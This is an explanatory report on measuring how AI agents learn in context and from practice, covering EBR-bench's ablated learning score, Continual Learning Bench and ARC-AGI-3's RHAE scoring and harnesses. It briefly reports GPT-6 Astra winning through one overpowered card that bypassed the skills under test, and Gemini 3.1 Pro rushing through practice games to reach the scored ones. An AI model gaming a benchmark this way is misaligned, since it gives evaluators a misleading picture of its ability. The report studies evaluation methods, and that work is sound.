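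Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-tuning vs. In-context Learning in Large Language Models*, compared fine-tuning with in-context learning on artificial languages, whose strings follow a randomised grammar. They gave 18 open models the same strings either as training data or in the prompt, without any instructions. Raw losses would be hard to compare across the two methods, so they tested whether a model could tell valid strings from invalid ones that differed by a single edit. The score is the probability that a random valid string gets a lower loss than a random invalid one, so guessing gives 0.5.

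Fine-tuning on enough strings, such as 512, brought every model above 0.99. In-context learning, with up to 32 strings in the prompt, averaged from 0.59 for the Llama-3 family to 0.78 for Qwen and Mistral. These figures are not directly comparable because the numbers of strings differ, but fine-tuning also scored higher in most models when both methods had the same number. In a few models, including Qwen-2.5-7B and Mistral-7B, in-context learning came close to fine-tuning.

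When Ghosh and colleagues changed rules of the grammar after the models had learned it, the two methods did about equally well, and both handled only the smallest change. In-context learning depended more on the symbols. It did worst when the language used tokens that rarely appeared in pretraining, even though the grammar was the same. A low score in context may therefore reflect unfamiliar symbols as well as weak learning of the rules.

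*Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) found that methods based on fine-tuning often beat in-context learning, even with only 10 to 100 examples. Fine-tuning a model and also putting the examples in its prompt did at least as well as the better of the two methods alone.

A model that matches its fine-tuned copy may still be far from ideal, because fine-tuning can also waste information. The result depends on how well the tester does the fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues criticise earlier studies that favoured in-context learning after fine-tuning for only one pass through the training data. They allowed up to 50 passes and used the best result, so the two methods had equal data but not equal computation. Their models had at most 13 billion parameters and no instruction training, so their results don't show how large the difference between the methods is for frontier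 models that reason. For closed models, the comparison is possible only if the developer offers fine-tuning.

On gluv, a tester can compare a model with a simple learner that remembers every amount it sees and just adds for the other digits. Sixteen examples with random last digits cover about 81% of the digits on average. Over many sets of examples, this learner would average about 89%. A model that averages 70% over the same sets is therefore missing much of what the examples show.

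## Measuring improvement with practice in AI agents

In the gluv tests, the tester chooses the examples the model can learn from, but an agent that learns by practice has to produce its own. It tries something, sees the result, and decides what to keep for the next attempt. This is still in-context learning, but the agent can fail in more ways. It may never try a good strategy, or may find one and not write it down.

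An agent's score can rise over repeated attempts even if practice didn't help. Suppose an agent plays an unfamiliar card game ten times and completes five objectives in the first game and nine in the last. It may have learned to play better, but it may also have spent the first game experimenting and only tried to win once the score counted, or the last game may have been easier. To find out, the tester needs a control run in which the same agent has to do its best without any practice. If it completes eight objectives in that run, practice accounts for only one of the four additional objectives.

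### A board game with eight practice rounds

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* uses this kind of control. The benchmark is built on the obscure card game mentioned earlier, in which the player explores a wilderness, deals with creatures and obstacles, and completes missions. It covers the first five in-game days of a campaign, which take an experienced person two to four hours, and has 21 objectives that the agent must discover. Epoch AI chose the game partly because it requires planning but very little spatial reasoning.

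In the standard test, an agent plays the same five days ten times. The agent knows from the start that the first eight playthroughs are practice and the last two count. Its score is the better of the last two. It has the rulebook, a card look-up tool, a map and a folder for notes.

Ten playthroughs produce far more text than fits in a model's context. When the context reaches a set limit, usually 250,000 tokens, the harness compacts it by replacing the history with a summary. This happens several times in a single playthrough. The agent can therefore carry a lesson from the second playthrough to the ninth only through the compaction summaries or its own notes.

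The quality of notes varies between models. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, GPT-6 Astra invented a compact notation for objects, positions and planned moves, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize had seen other models do something similar, but found Astra's notes unusually precise and dense. Good notes don't measure learning, though, because an agent may write down a rule correctly and then ignore it.

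### Subtracting a run without practice

Epoch AI calls its measure the ablated learning score, because it compares the full test with an "ablated" version that leaves out the practice. In this version, the agent plays only two games and knows that it must score as high as possible immediately. The learning score is

L = best of 2 scored games after practice − best of 2 games without practice

Both runs have to use the best of two games, because taking the best of several attempts raises a score by luck. If an agent's scores follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of σ, the better of two games will be about 0.56σ above the average. With the best of two in both runs,

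L ≈ (average after practice − average without practice) + 0.56 × (σ after − σ without)

The luck cancels out if the scores vary by the same amount in both runs. If practice made an agent take more risks, and σ rose from two objectives to four, L would be about 1.1 even if the average did not change.

The control run includes some practice, because the agent can use what it learned in its first game when it plays the second. L measures what eight further games added, so an agent that learned everything important in one game would have a learning score near zero, as would one that never learned. Reporting the two control games separately would help distinguish these two cases.

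### From flat scores to gains of several objectives

Epoch AI found almost no learning when it launched the benchmark in July 2026. It looked at scores over 10 or 30 playthroughs and had not yet introduced the control run. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reports roughly flat scores for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all far below an expert human player's 20 objectives.

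GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 scored higher than their predecessors, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, from the first playthroughs onwards. If one model completes four objectives in every game and its successor completes seven, the successor's final score is three higher, but neither model has improved with practice. Epoch AI's public leaderboard ranks models by final score, and Epoch AI has analysed its learning experiments internally since September 2026, so a model's place on the leaderboard does not show how much it learned.

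Epoch AI also measured a more basic skill, avoiding damage. In Earthborne Rangers, damage removes cards from the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty. Random play lost 3.5 cards per round to damage, so a day lasted about five rounds. The expert lost about 0.6 per round and played about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 lost 2.1 per round and played fewer than eight. This measure can reveal learning that is too small to produce another completed objective, but it showed no clear improvement either.

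Changes in performance during a run can also be misleading. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost very few cards in games 21 to 24 of a 30-game run because it was ending practice games as quickly as possible to reach the scored ones, but this looks like a sudden improvement in tactics. Comparing only the scored games with a separate control run avoids this problem.

The agents kept returning to a few of the 32 broad types of deck, even though the strongest deck might allow twice the maximum score of the weakest. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter or a fifth as many decks as GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.1. An agent that plays the same deck eight times can learn to play it better, but it won't find out whether another deck is stronger.

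In the summer, learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Epoch AI had reported that in one experimental setting, Claude Opus 5.5 completed five more objectives with ten playthroughs than with two, and other frontier models completed two or three more.

The gain of five is the best result from several models and settings, so luck probably contributed to it. Epoch AI now normally repeats each test five times. If an agent's results had a standard deviation of three objectives between runs, a learning score based on five runs of each kind would have a standard error of about 1.9. A gain of two or three objectives in one model would then be weak evidence, though similar gains across several models would be more convincing.

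In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou identifies three newer models, Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2, as the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. This description is stricter than the October results might suggest, since Opus 5.5 had already improved in one setting. The July conclusion that frontier models do not improve at this game with practice is now out of date.

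### How the context limit changes the score

Epoch AI revised the benchmark three times between July and September, partly because it mattered a lot when the harness compacts the context. The table compares a compaction limit of 250,000 tokens with one close to the model's maximum. Positive numbers mean the model did better with the lower limit.

| Model | Difference in final score (percentage points) | Difference in objectives |
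|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | +13.3 | +2.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | +4.3 | +0.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | +3.4 | +0.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude Fable 5 | −11.9 | −2.5 |

Changing this setting changed the difference between GPT-5.5's and Fable 5's scores by 5.3 objectives, more than the largest learning gain Epoch AI reported in October. A ranking at either limit would have partly reflected how well that limit suited each model.

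For a time, Epoch AI ran every model at both limits and published the better score. This is fairer than using a limit that handicaps some models, but taking the better of two scores also raises results by chance. Since September, it has used 250,000 tokens for all models except the Claude Fable models, the only ones it found to benefit significantly from a higher limit.

The same limit can affect the two runs behind a learning score differently, because an agent that plays ten games goes through many more compactions than one that plays two. If each summary loses some useful detail, the longer run loses more, and the result looks like poor learning.

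Other revisions make it hard to compare scores from different months. The first version averaged the last fifth of the playthroughs, whereas the second took the better of the last two, which raises the score even if the agent hasn't changed. Epoch AI also began telling agents that an expert had reached 20 objectives, and later made it clearer that agents had to discover the objectives themselves. Anyone measuring a trend in learning should use results from one version or rerun the models under the new rules.

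### One card that bypassed the game

According to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card. The card let the model avoid much of the travel and damage management that Epoch AI wanted to test.

Using the card was legal, and the best player in Epoch AI's human trial had used it too. Earlier models had also played it, but none had worked out how to exploit it fully. The perfect final scores are consistent with Astra either discovering the card's power through practice or seeing it as soon as it read the card. If Astra discovered it through practice, it learned. If it saw the possibility immediately, it would have scored close to 21 with or without practice, and its learning score would have been close to zero.

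Epoch AI banned the card in September because it wanted to measure a broad range of skills, and one trick could now replace most of them. Changing the rules after seeing a result risks removing an achievement that the designers didn't expect. Epoch AI reduced that risk by testing several other strong models with and without the card. Their scores did not change significantly, so Epoch AI kept the older results. It planned to continue running new models with the card allowed as a side experiment.

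The human trial ended in August, before the ban. The player with the top human score of 21 could therefore use the card, but the newest models on the leaderboard can't.

### The strategy guide as a check

A flat learning curve can mean that an agent discovered nothing useful, or that it knew what to do but couldn't carry it out. To separate these explanations, Epoch AI gave agents a strategy guide written by an experienced player. In the July tests, the guide raised their scores by 2 to 3.5 objectives.

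The guide helped the models, so there was something worth learning and they could use some of it. Their own eight or more practice games had not helped them as much, so part of the problem was finding the lessons or writing them down. But even with the guide, the models stayed well below the expert, which suggests that poor play despite good advice was also part of the problem.

Epoch AI later replaced the guide with a more detailed one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps to follow, which had a larger effect. The new guide is a better check on how high a model can score, but a worse standard for learning. An agent following step-by-step instructions needs less understanding than one with only general advice, so a large gain from the guide doesn't mean practice should have produced the same gain.

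### What the outside auditors recommended

Epoch AI hired Generality Labs, a company that audits benchmarks, to examine the first version. The auditors praised the game and found a bug, which Epoch AI fixed. They were more critical of the game as a test of learning, writing that it "frustrates and weakens itself through under-eliciting", meaning that the set-up kept models from showing what they could do. They found notes full of irrelevant anecdotes, and contradictions that agents never corrected.

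| Auditors' recommendation | Epoch AI's reply |
|---|---|
| Run the test without notes or compaction | Used the two-game control run as an approximation |
| Make agents reorganise their notes regularly | Declined, because organising notes is part of the ability it wants to measure |
| Allow many more playthroughs | Tried 18, then stopped because they cost much more and had little effect |
| Warn agents before compaction and time it to fall between games | Declined, because agents must cope with compaction in other long tasks |
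| Use the same compaction method for every model | Declined, because users would normally have the developer's own method |

Epoch AI's test measures how well models learn with little help, using the tools their developers provide. Epoch AI accepts that the models could probably learn more than the test shows. The test is reasonable for predicting how an agent will perform in ordinary use, but less suitable for comparing the underlying models, because a better compaction service could give one of them a larger gain.

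In September, before Gemini 4 Neon and Fable 5.2 came out, Epoch AI dropped its 18-game runs after finding that longer practice had no benefit. An agent that learns nothing in eight games is unlikely to do better after sixteen, but the finding may not hold for models that do improve.

The two-game control also only partly satisfies the first recommendation. It shows how much the additional practice helped, but the agent can take notes and compact its context in both runs, so the comparison can't show which of these preserved what the agent learned. Epoch AI judged that removing both would make the test impractical, because the models fill their contexts several times in each game, but it could have removed only the notes.

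Epoch AI has since added a version in which a lead agent can direct up to four others, each playing its own game. It hoped this would make the agents less likely to repeat one strategy. Any gain in that version reflects the whole team's performance, including how well the agents share what they find, so it should be reported separately from the single-agent result.

### Why the human score is calculated differently

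Epoch AI recruited 15 people through personal and professional networks, of whom 13 remained in the published data. They played through a text interface built on the same game engine as the agents' version, with ten playthroughs at most. The human learning score is

best of the final 2 games − best of the first 2 games

People can't forget games they have already played, so they can't do a separate control run the way a fresh copy of a model can. Epoch AI therefore took each person's starting score from the beginning of the same run. The formulas for people and models look similar, but the human players knew that their first two games would not count, whereas a model in the control run was told that its games would.

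If people used their early games to explore, their starting scores understate their initial ability, and their measured gains are too large. The pay structure added to the incentive to explore, because participants earned a 25% bonus for a final score of at least 10 and another 25% for at least 15, but no bonus for a high starting score. Epoch AI reviewed the game records and saw nobody playing the first games without trying to score well, which makes a large distortion less likely. A smaller one is still possible, because a player who is trying to score well may still play an unfamiliar card to see what it does.

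Participants could also stop early if they first declared that their next two games would be the ones scored. This prevented them from choosing their best games afterwards, but they could still wait until they felt ready. The two people who dropped out may have been learning more slowly than the rest, which would raise the average gain of those who stayed. Some participants already knew the game and had less left to learn, which would lower the average gain.

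For a proper control with people, the tester could randomly assign some newcomers to play two games that count and others to play ten, then compare the groups. This needs many more participants, because people differ in skill and each person is no longer compared with themselves. An easier option is to apply the human formula to the models too, alongside their ablated score, to see how much the choice of formula matters.

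### Resetting the agent before every task

EBR-bench repeats one game, while *Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on sequences of different but related problems. The benchmark comes from researchers at Berkeley, Wisconsin and the company Snorkel AI, and is unrelated to the similarly named CL-bench from Tencent and Fudan University. Its six sequences contain 301 problems in all, including database questions, sales forecasts and poker against opponents with exploitable habits.

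In the database sequence, an agent answers 40 questions about product reviews. The tables have unhelpful names, and some store prices in cents while others use dollars. The agent can make up to 15 exploratory queries per question, and its reward is the share of those queries it leaves unused. An agent that remembers how the database works should need fewer queries on later questions. Halfway through, the researchers rename tables and reformat columns, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

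Questions in such a sequence differ in difficulty, so the researchers run it twice. The "stateful" system keeps its memory from one problem to the next. For the stateless baseline, they reset the same system before every problem. The gain on problem t is

gₜ = reward with memory − reward without memory

Suppose an agent with a budget of 15 queries per question uses 12 on the first question, saving 20%, and 3 on the tenth, saving 80%. Its savings rise by 60 points. If the reset agent uses 4 queries on the tenth question, saving 73%, then memory accounts for about 7 of those points, and the rest come from the tenth question being easier.

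Asawa and colleagues combine the sequences using normalised gain, a measure from physics teaching, with each system's stateless reward as the starting score. The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in context, achieved 25.4% of the possible improvement. The table shows the gains for three models with different kinds of memory, taken from the paper and the leaderboard page, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench*.

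| Model | Memory | Gain in the paper (%) | Gain on the leaderboard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Whole history in context | 25.4 ± 3.6 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Claude Code, a coding agent with compaction | 23.9 ± 5.7 | 24.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Notepad that the model updates | 18.2 ± 3.4 | 18.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | Whole history in context | 20.1 ± 9.1 | 18.9 |
| GPT-5.4 | Mem0, which retrieves relevant memories | 20.2 ± 5.9 | 22.4 |
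| GPT-5.4 | Notepad that the model updates | 7.8 ± 3.0 | 15.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | ACE, which maintains a playbook | 8.6 ± 2.5 | 7.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Whole history in context | 6.2 ± 3.8 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Notepad that the model updates | 9.4 ± 3.0 | 8.1 |

Asawa and colleagues conclude that simply keeping the history outperforms dedicated memory systems. The gains support this for Sonnet, but not for every model. With GPT-5.4, Mem0 did as well as the full history in the paper and better on the leaderboard. Gemini gained more with a notepad than with the full history in both. The figure for GPT-5.4's notepad doubled between the paper and the leaderboard, moving it from below ACE to well above it. The error margins cover differences between repeated runs of the same six sequences, so they don't show how well the ranking would hold on new sequences.

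The choice of memory can still make a large difference. In one sequence on the leaderboard, all twelve systems had the same total reward without memory, about 19.8. GPT-5.4 added 26.4 to that when it kept the whole history and 0.02 when it used ACE. A tester who saw only the ACE result would have greatly underestimated how much the model could learn.

A gain from memory may come from keeping records, without any improvement in skill. In the radio sequence, an agent receives 90 scans and has to list the channels that transmitters use, including currently silent ones. An agent whose memory is reset before each scan can report only the signals in the latest one. A simple program that kept a list of every signal it had detected would probably gain a lot too. Asawa and colleagues found clear gains on this sequence, but almost none on the medical one, where agents had to combine studies with different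 definitions and misleading correlations.

In Snorkel AI's talk *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), the project's leader, Parth Asawa, described an agent that learned poorly while forecasting sales of bed frames in New York. After learning that its first number was too high, the agent chose a lower one, which proved too low. It then went back to the first number instead of trying one in between, even though its context contained all the evidence it needed. Asawa also accepts that a weak system can show a large gain because it starts badly, so the benchmark reports reward and cost alongside gain.

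The models in the table are at least eight months old, and the benchmark has not yet been run on systems that update their weights as they work. The low scores are so far a poor guide to what the strongest agents of late 2026 can learn. The stateless baseline is still useful for testing those agents, as long as the reset removes only their memory.

Many agent tests with practice still report only a final score. In *StarSkirmish Bench v0.2* (McPheeters, 2026), models get an hour to write a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, and can test it against other programs. The best predictor of a model's final win rate is how many practice games it played against the seven strongest opponents. Practice may have improved the programs, but stronger models may also write a working program sooner and so have more time to practise. McPheeters could separate these explanations by saving each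 model's first working program and playing it against the same opponents, or by running some attempts with practice games switched off.

### Four ablations for a practice test

The full run, with practice and the agent's own notes, needs at least four comparisons. The scores below are invented examples for a game with 21 objectives.

| Run | What the agent can use in the scored games | Score |
|---|---|---|
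| Full run | Its own notes and compaction summaries | 9 |
| No practice | The rules only | 6 |
| No notes | Compaction summaries from its practice games | 7 |
| Another agent's notes | Those notes, without practice of its own | 11 |
| Expert notes | A strategy guide, without practice of its own | 14 |

Here, practice raised the agent's score by three objectives, two of which depended on taking notes. The agent did better with another agent's notes than with its own, so it could use better notes than it wrote. Expert notes raised its score further. If they had raised it only from 6 to 7, the agent's main problem would probably have been playing the game, and better note-taking would not have helped much.

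The no-notes run has to keep the compaction summaries, because without them the agent would be back in its starting state and the run would be another no-practice run.

A strong model might write useful advice from the rulebook before playing a single game, so the tester should compare the notes it writes before and after practice. It also helps to give the practised copy's notes to a fresh copy of the tested model. If the fresh copy also scores 9, the notes contain nearly everything useful from the eight games. A score of 7 would mean that the practised copy was relying on something it hadn't written down.

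All runs should use the same rules, context limit, number of scored games and reasoning allowance per game. Five repeats each of the full run and the no-practice run take 60 playthroughs per model. The no-notes run adds 50, but the two runs with supplied notes add only 20 in total because they need no practice games.

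## Comparing AI and human learning efficiency on new games

Epoch AI's board-game test measures what an agent gains from playing the same game repeatedly, while ARC-AGI-3 covers only the first attempt. ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs ARC-AGI-3, gives an agent a game with no stated rules or goal and compares the number of actions it takes with the number taken by people who are also new to the game. François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, designed the benchmark around his view that intelligence is efficiency at acquiring skills.

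Of the 135 games, ARC Prize has published 25, uses 55 "semi-private" ones to test commercial models, and keeps the other 55 for its competition. On each turn, the agent sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. It can press one of up to five keys, undo its last move or click on a cell. Nothing moves between turns, so fast reactions don't help. The launch prompt contained the words "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." and instructions on how to reply, but nothing about the game itself.

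According to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the games' designers avoided words, numbers and cultural symbols, such as green for "go". Every game has several levels, starting with an easy one. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones, so a player has to remember what worked.

### From actions to a score

The score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE. ARC Prize calculates it in five steps.

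1. **Find the human baseline.** About ten members of the public try each game once. For each level, ARC Prize ranks the people who completed it by the number of actions they took, and uses the median person's count. If the number of people is even, it takes the slower of the middle two.
2. **Square the ratio.** The level score is (human baseline / agent's actions)². A level the agent doesn't complete scores zero.
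3. **Cap the level score at 115%.** This stops one lucky shortcut from dominating the result.
4. **Average the levels of each game.** Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. The game score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent completed.
5. **Average the games.** Every game counts equally.

Suppose the human baseline on a level is 40 actions and an agent takes 80. Its level score is

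(40/80)² = 25%

If this is the fourth of five levels, and the agent matched the baseline on the first three but failed the last, its game score is

(1 × 100% + 2 × 100% + 3 × 100% + 4 × 25% + 5 × 0%) / 15 ≈ 47%

Without the squaring, 80 actions would earn 50% on that level. ARC Prize squares the ratio to separate near-human play from much less efficient play. The forum user momom2 objects that squaring penalises below-human performance for no good reason and that the weights favour the hardest levels.

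The penalty for extra actions can change a ranking. In *Continual Harness*, Karten ran Gemini 3.1 Pro on the public games with two harnesses, Hermes and Continual Harness. The model completed 70 levels with Hermes and 64 with Continual Harness, but it scored 8.25% with Hermes and 20.54% with Continual Harness. On the levels it completed, it averaged 15.3 times the human number of actions with Hermes and 1.48 times with Continual Harness. Hermes also had a looser limit on actions, so the model could take far more of them to finish a level. ARC Prize's own tests stop an agent at five times the human count, so any completed level scores at least 4%.

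### What counts as human performance

A score of 100% is well above the average person's score. OpenAI estimated from the game records that the average tester would score 48%. The baseline for each level includes only the people who completed it, and many don't get that far. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the public games, of which 145 (42%) finished the game. ARC Prize describes the games as "100% solvable by humans" because at least two people beat each one.

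The baseline can also depend on very few people. Only two of twelve players finished the public game sp80, so the baseline for its last level comes from the slower of the two. ARC Prize originally based it on the second-best player but switched to the median in April 2026 because one lucky early choice could set a baseline that was hard to match.

Under the rule in ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, an agent can reach 100% on a game without matching the baseline on every level. In a five-level game, an agent that scored 115% on each of the first four levels would need only 70% on the last, which allows about 20% more actions than the baseline. The formula in the technical report caps the ratio before squaring it, which would allow level scores of up to 132% and about 68% more actions on the last level. The report's text gives the cap as 115%, so the formula is probably a mistake,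 but anyone reproducing the scores should check which version the code uses.

### From 0.5% to 100% in eight months

The table shows scores on the semi-private games. The Standard and Provider Adapter harnesses differ in what the model can remember between moves.

| Reported | Model | Standard harness (%) | Provider Adapter harness (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5 | – |
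| June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 1.5 | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8 | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |

The December figures come from *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026), a news report on the results the Foundation released on 4 December. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model to reach 100%, and Fable 5.2 had the highest score with the Standard harness.

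ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median tested human on 96% of levels. This figure probably comes from the Provider Adapter runs, since an agent that beat the baseline on 96% of all levels would score far more than 62.7%. In March, the best models could hardly play these games, but by September one model was more efficient than most people who finished the games.

When the strongest models run with an adapter, they score so close to 100% that the benchmark can no longer rank them. Their scores still differ under the Standard harness, but those scores also depend on how well a model performs after losing part of its memory.

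### What the model remembers between moves

A game can take hundreds of moves, and the model answers a separate request for each one. Before its first move, it might reason that the blue square is probably the player and that the keys seem to rotate it. The harness determines whether the model can still read that reasoning on the next move.

In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Ilan Bigio and Ted Sanders looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores and found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its past moves and the brief notes it had written beside them, but not the plans behind those moves. Once the history exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest messages.

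Bigio and Sanders changed two settings to keep GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning from one move to the next and to compact long histories instead of cutting them off. The model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced a sixth as much text because it no longer had to work out the game again on every move.

ARC Prize used its Provider Adapter harness, which includes both features, for GPT-6 Astra in September. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes that the model saves. The table shows Astra's results at four levels of reasoning effort.

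| Reasoning effort | Standard (%) | Cost | Provider Adapter (%) | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6 | $48,090 | 98.4 | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8 | $40,705 | 99.9 | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3 | $37,317 | 98.4 | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7 | $26,098 | 98.6 | $17,332 |

The two headline scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from different effort levels. When both use the same effort level, the gap ranges from 36 points at maximum effort to 60 at medium. More reasoning per move makes up for only some of the lost memory. Higher effort also cost less overall, because Astra finished the games in fewer moves.

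With the adapter, the differences between effort levels are too small to interpret. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run without averaging, so the highest of four scores will be slightly too high by luck.

### Which score belongs to the model

*Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model* (Constantin, 2026) argues that Astra's score is 62.7%, the result with the same minimal set-up that every company's model gets. The *ARC-AGI-3* technical report had made a similar case in the spring, arguing that a truly general system would not need task-specific help from outside.

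OpenAI says the scores were low because the model's reasoning was not retained between moves. It trains its models with their reasoning retained and runs them that way in ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex. The human testers could also remember their thinking from the previous move. OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives only the 99.9% figure.

According to the blog Noqta, Chollet rules out harnesses "custom-made to solve the benchmark" but accepts general-purpose settings that every customer can use. Retained reasoning and compaction are allowed under this rule because they contain no advice about the games. ARC Prize now publishes scores for both harnesses, which it says "answer different evaluation questions".

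Both scores depend on the harness as well as the model. Even the 62.7% depends on notes that the Standard harness carries forward. The adapter score is the better guide to what Astra can do in ordinary use, and it is fairer for comparisons with people, who keep their memories. The Standard score is more useful for comparing companies, but the same harness doesn't affect every model equally. A model that writes thorough notes in its replies loses less when its private reasoning disappears, which may partly explain why Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6.2 Astra on the Standard harness. Fable 5.2 has no adapter score, so we can't tell whether it would still be ahead with an adapter.

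Attributing Astra's 99.9% score to the harness and not the model also overstates the harness's role, since similar settings took GPT-5.6 Sol to only 38.3%. Sol's result came from the public games and Astra's from a different set. ARC Prize's technical report says the public games are easier, but its later testing policy says they are harder. Sol's official scores, 13.3% on the public games and 7.8% on the semi-private ones, fit the technical report. If the public games are easier, the two scores understate Astra's lead.

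### Harnesses written for the games

Custom harnesses raised scores much more than the two settings did. *NVIDIA-labs OO Agents* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 85.1% inside NVIDIA's harness, which requires the agent to predict the result of each batch of moves before making it. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened in the game, and use it to plan.

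The 99% score is partly due to selection. Zeng and colleagues ran Claude Opus 4.8 on every game, reran any game where it scored below 80 with the stronger Claude Fable 5, and kept the higher score for each. GPT-5.6 Sol, with the same kind of fallback, scored 95%. Both are still far above Sol's 13.3% in the official harness, but a score from one attempt per game would be lower.

It is also hard to know how much a harness's designers learned from the public games. To demonstrate the extreme case, ARC Prize released a harness that scores 100% on these games by replaying human moves. In a fairer test, it hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the games and tested them on the rest. A harness from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but on another game the model scored 0% with or without the harness. *Executable World Models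 for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) acknowledges that only the private games can show whether its tools are general or were indirectly adapted to the public ones.

### The 2026 competition

ARC Prize's competition on the data-science site Kaggle avoids some of these problems, because entries run offline on limited hardware and play games that only a small group of people has seen. Faisal reports that Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%. The $700,000 grand prize, which requires 100%, remains unclaimed. A year earlier, the company won a preview competition with 12.58%, using a small network that learned which actions would change the screen.

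The Duck, Tufa Labs' entry at the June milestone, already worked very differently. It used an open 27-billion-parameter model that played by writing and running Python, and it dropped its oldest messages when the context filled up. The team told ARC Prize that hand-made tools had hurt performance, and that the gains came from better base models and giving the model images as well as text.

*No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that comes close to a pure case of in-context learning. Each agent tests ideas about a game's rules in short batches of actions. It saves confirmed rules, rejected ideas and reusable scripts to files, which it can read after its context fills up and restarts. Frieder trained no weights on the test games, so an agent could learn about a game during play only through its context and files.

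This system scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard. That isn't directly comparable with Tufa Labs' winning score, because Kaggle decides the winners on a separate private leaderboard. After six hours, one of Frieder's selected entries also switched to weights that Frieder had trained beforehand with reinforcement learning. That training may have improved the agent's general skill at such games, but the weights contained nothing about the particular games in the test.

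### What the action count leaves out

RHAE measures how efficiently an agent plays a new game, which is different from how much it learned. The benchmark has no equivalent of Epoch AI's run without practice. An agent that finishes a level in 40 actions would get the same score whether it explored well, quickly worked out the rules from what it saw, or benefited from the game's resemblance to something in its training.

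Subtracting the fewest actions a level requires from each player's total would separate out some of the exploration. ARC Prize estimates this minimum for each level, assuming the player fully understands it. If the minimum is 25 for the level with a baseline of 40, the median person used 15 extra actions on exploration and mistakes, and the agent that took 80 used 55. The agent took twice as many actions overall, but nearly four times as many extra ones.

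The score also doesn't count computation, including reasoning and tool calls, so an agent can write a simulation of the game, try thousands of plans in it and submit only the best one. Astra's 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $130 for a session of roughly nine games, plus $5 for each game they finished, which comes to less than $20 per game. Astra used actions more efficiently than people but cost much more per game. ARC Prize publishes the cost beside each score.

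Training on similar games is the hardest part to assess. ARC Prize believes that frontier models had already been exposed to its earlier benchmarks in training. As evidence, it cites a reasoning trace in which Gemini 3 Deep Think correctly used the colour code of those puzzles, although the prompt mentioned neither the benchmark nor the code.

ARC Prize made the private games deliberately different from the public ones and requires developers not to store the semi-private games during testing. These measures protect against memorised solutions, but not against gains from practice at exploring grid games in general. The Standard score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about two months, and nobody outside OpenAI knows how much of the rise came from such practice. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) says the key open question is how robust the ability is.

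### Turning the score into a gain

Continual Learning Bench measures the gain from memory by resetting the agent before every problem, and a tester could do the same before every level of a game. The reset has to wipe the agent's messages, private reasoning, summaries and files. The gain on a level is the score with memory minus the score after a reset.

To start the agent on level 4, the tester replays a stored solution to the first three levels without showing it to the agent. Level 1 is a useful check on the set-up because there is nothing to wipe, so the average gain should be close to zero.

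Here are two invented agents on a final level with a human baseline of 40 actions.

| Agent | Actions with memory | Actions after a reset | Score with memory | Score after a reset | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Builds on earlier levels | 50 | 100 | 64% | 16% | 48 points |
| Works out each level at once | 40 | 44 | 100% | 83% | 17 points |

The agent with the lower RHAE score learned more from the earlier levels. Ranking the two agents by RHAE alone therefore shows which one plays better, but gives the wrong order for how much they learned during the game.

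Because RHAE squares the ratio, the tester should also report the action counts. Dividing the number of actions after a reset by the number with memory gives 2.0 and 1.1 for these agents, and this calculation doesn't need the human baseline. It works only when the agent finishes the level in both runs. If the reset agent hits the action limit, the number of actions it would have needed is unknown, so the tester can report only a lower bound on the ratio.

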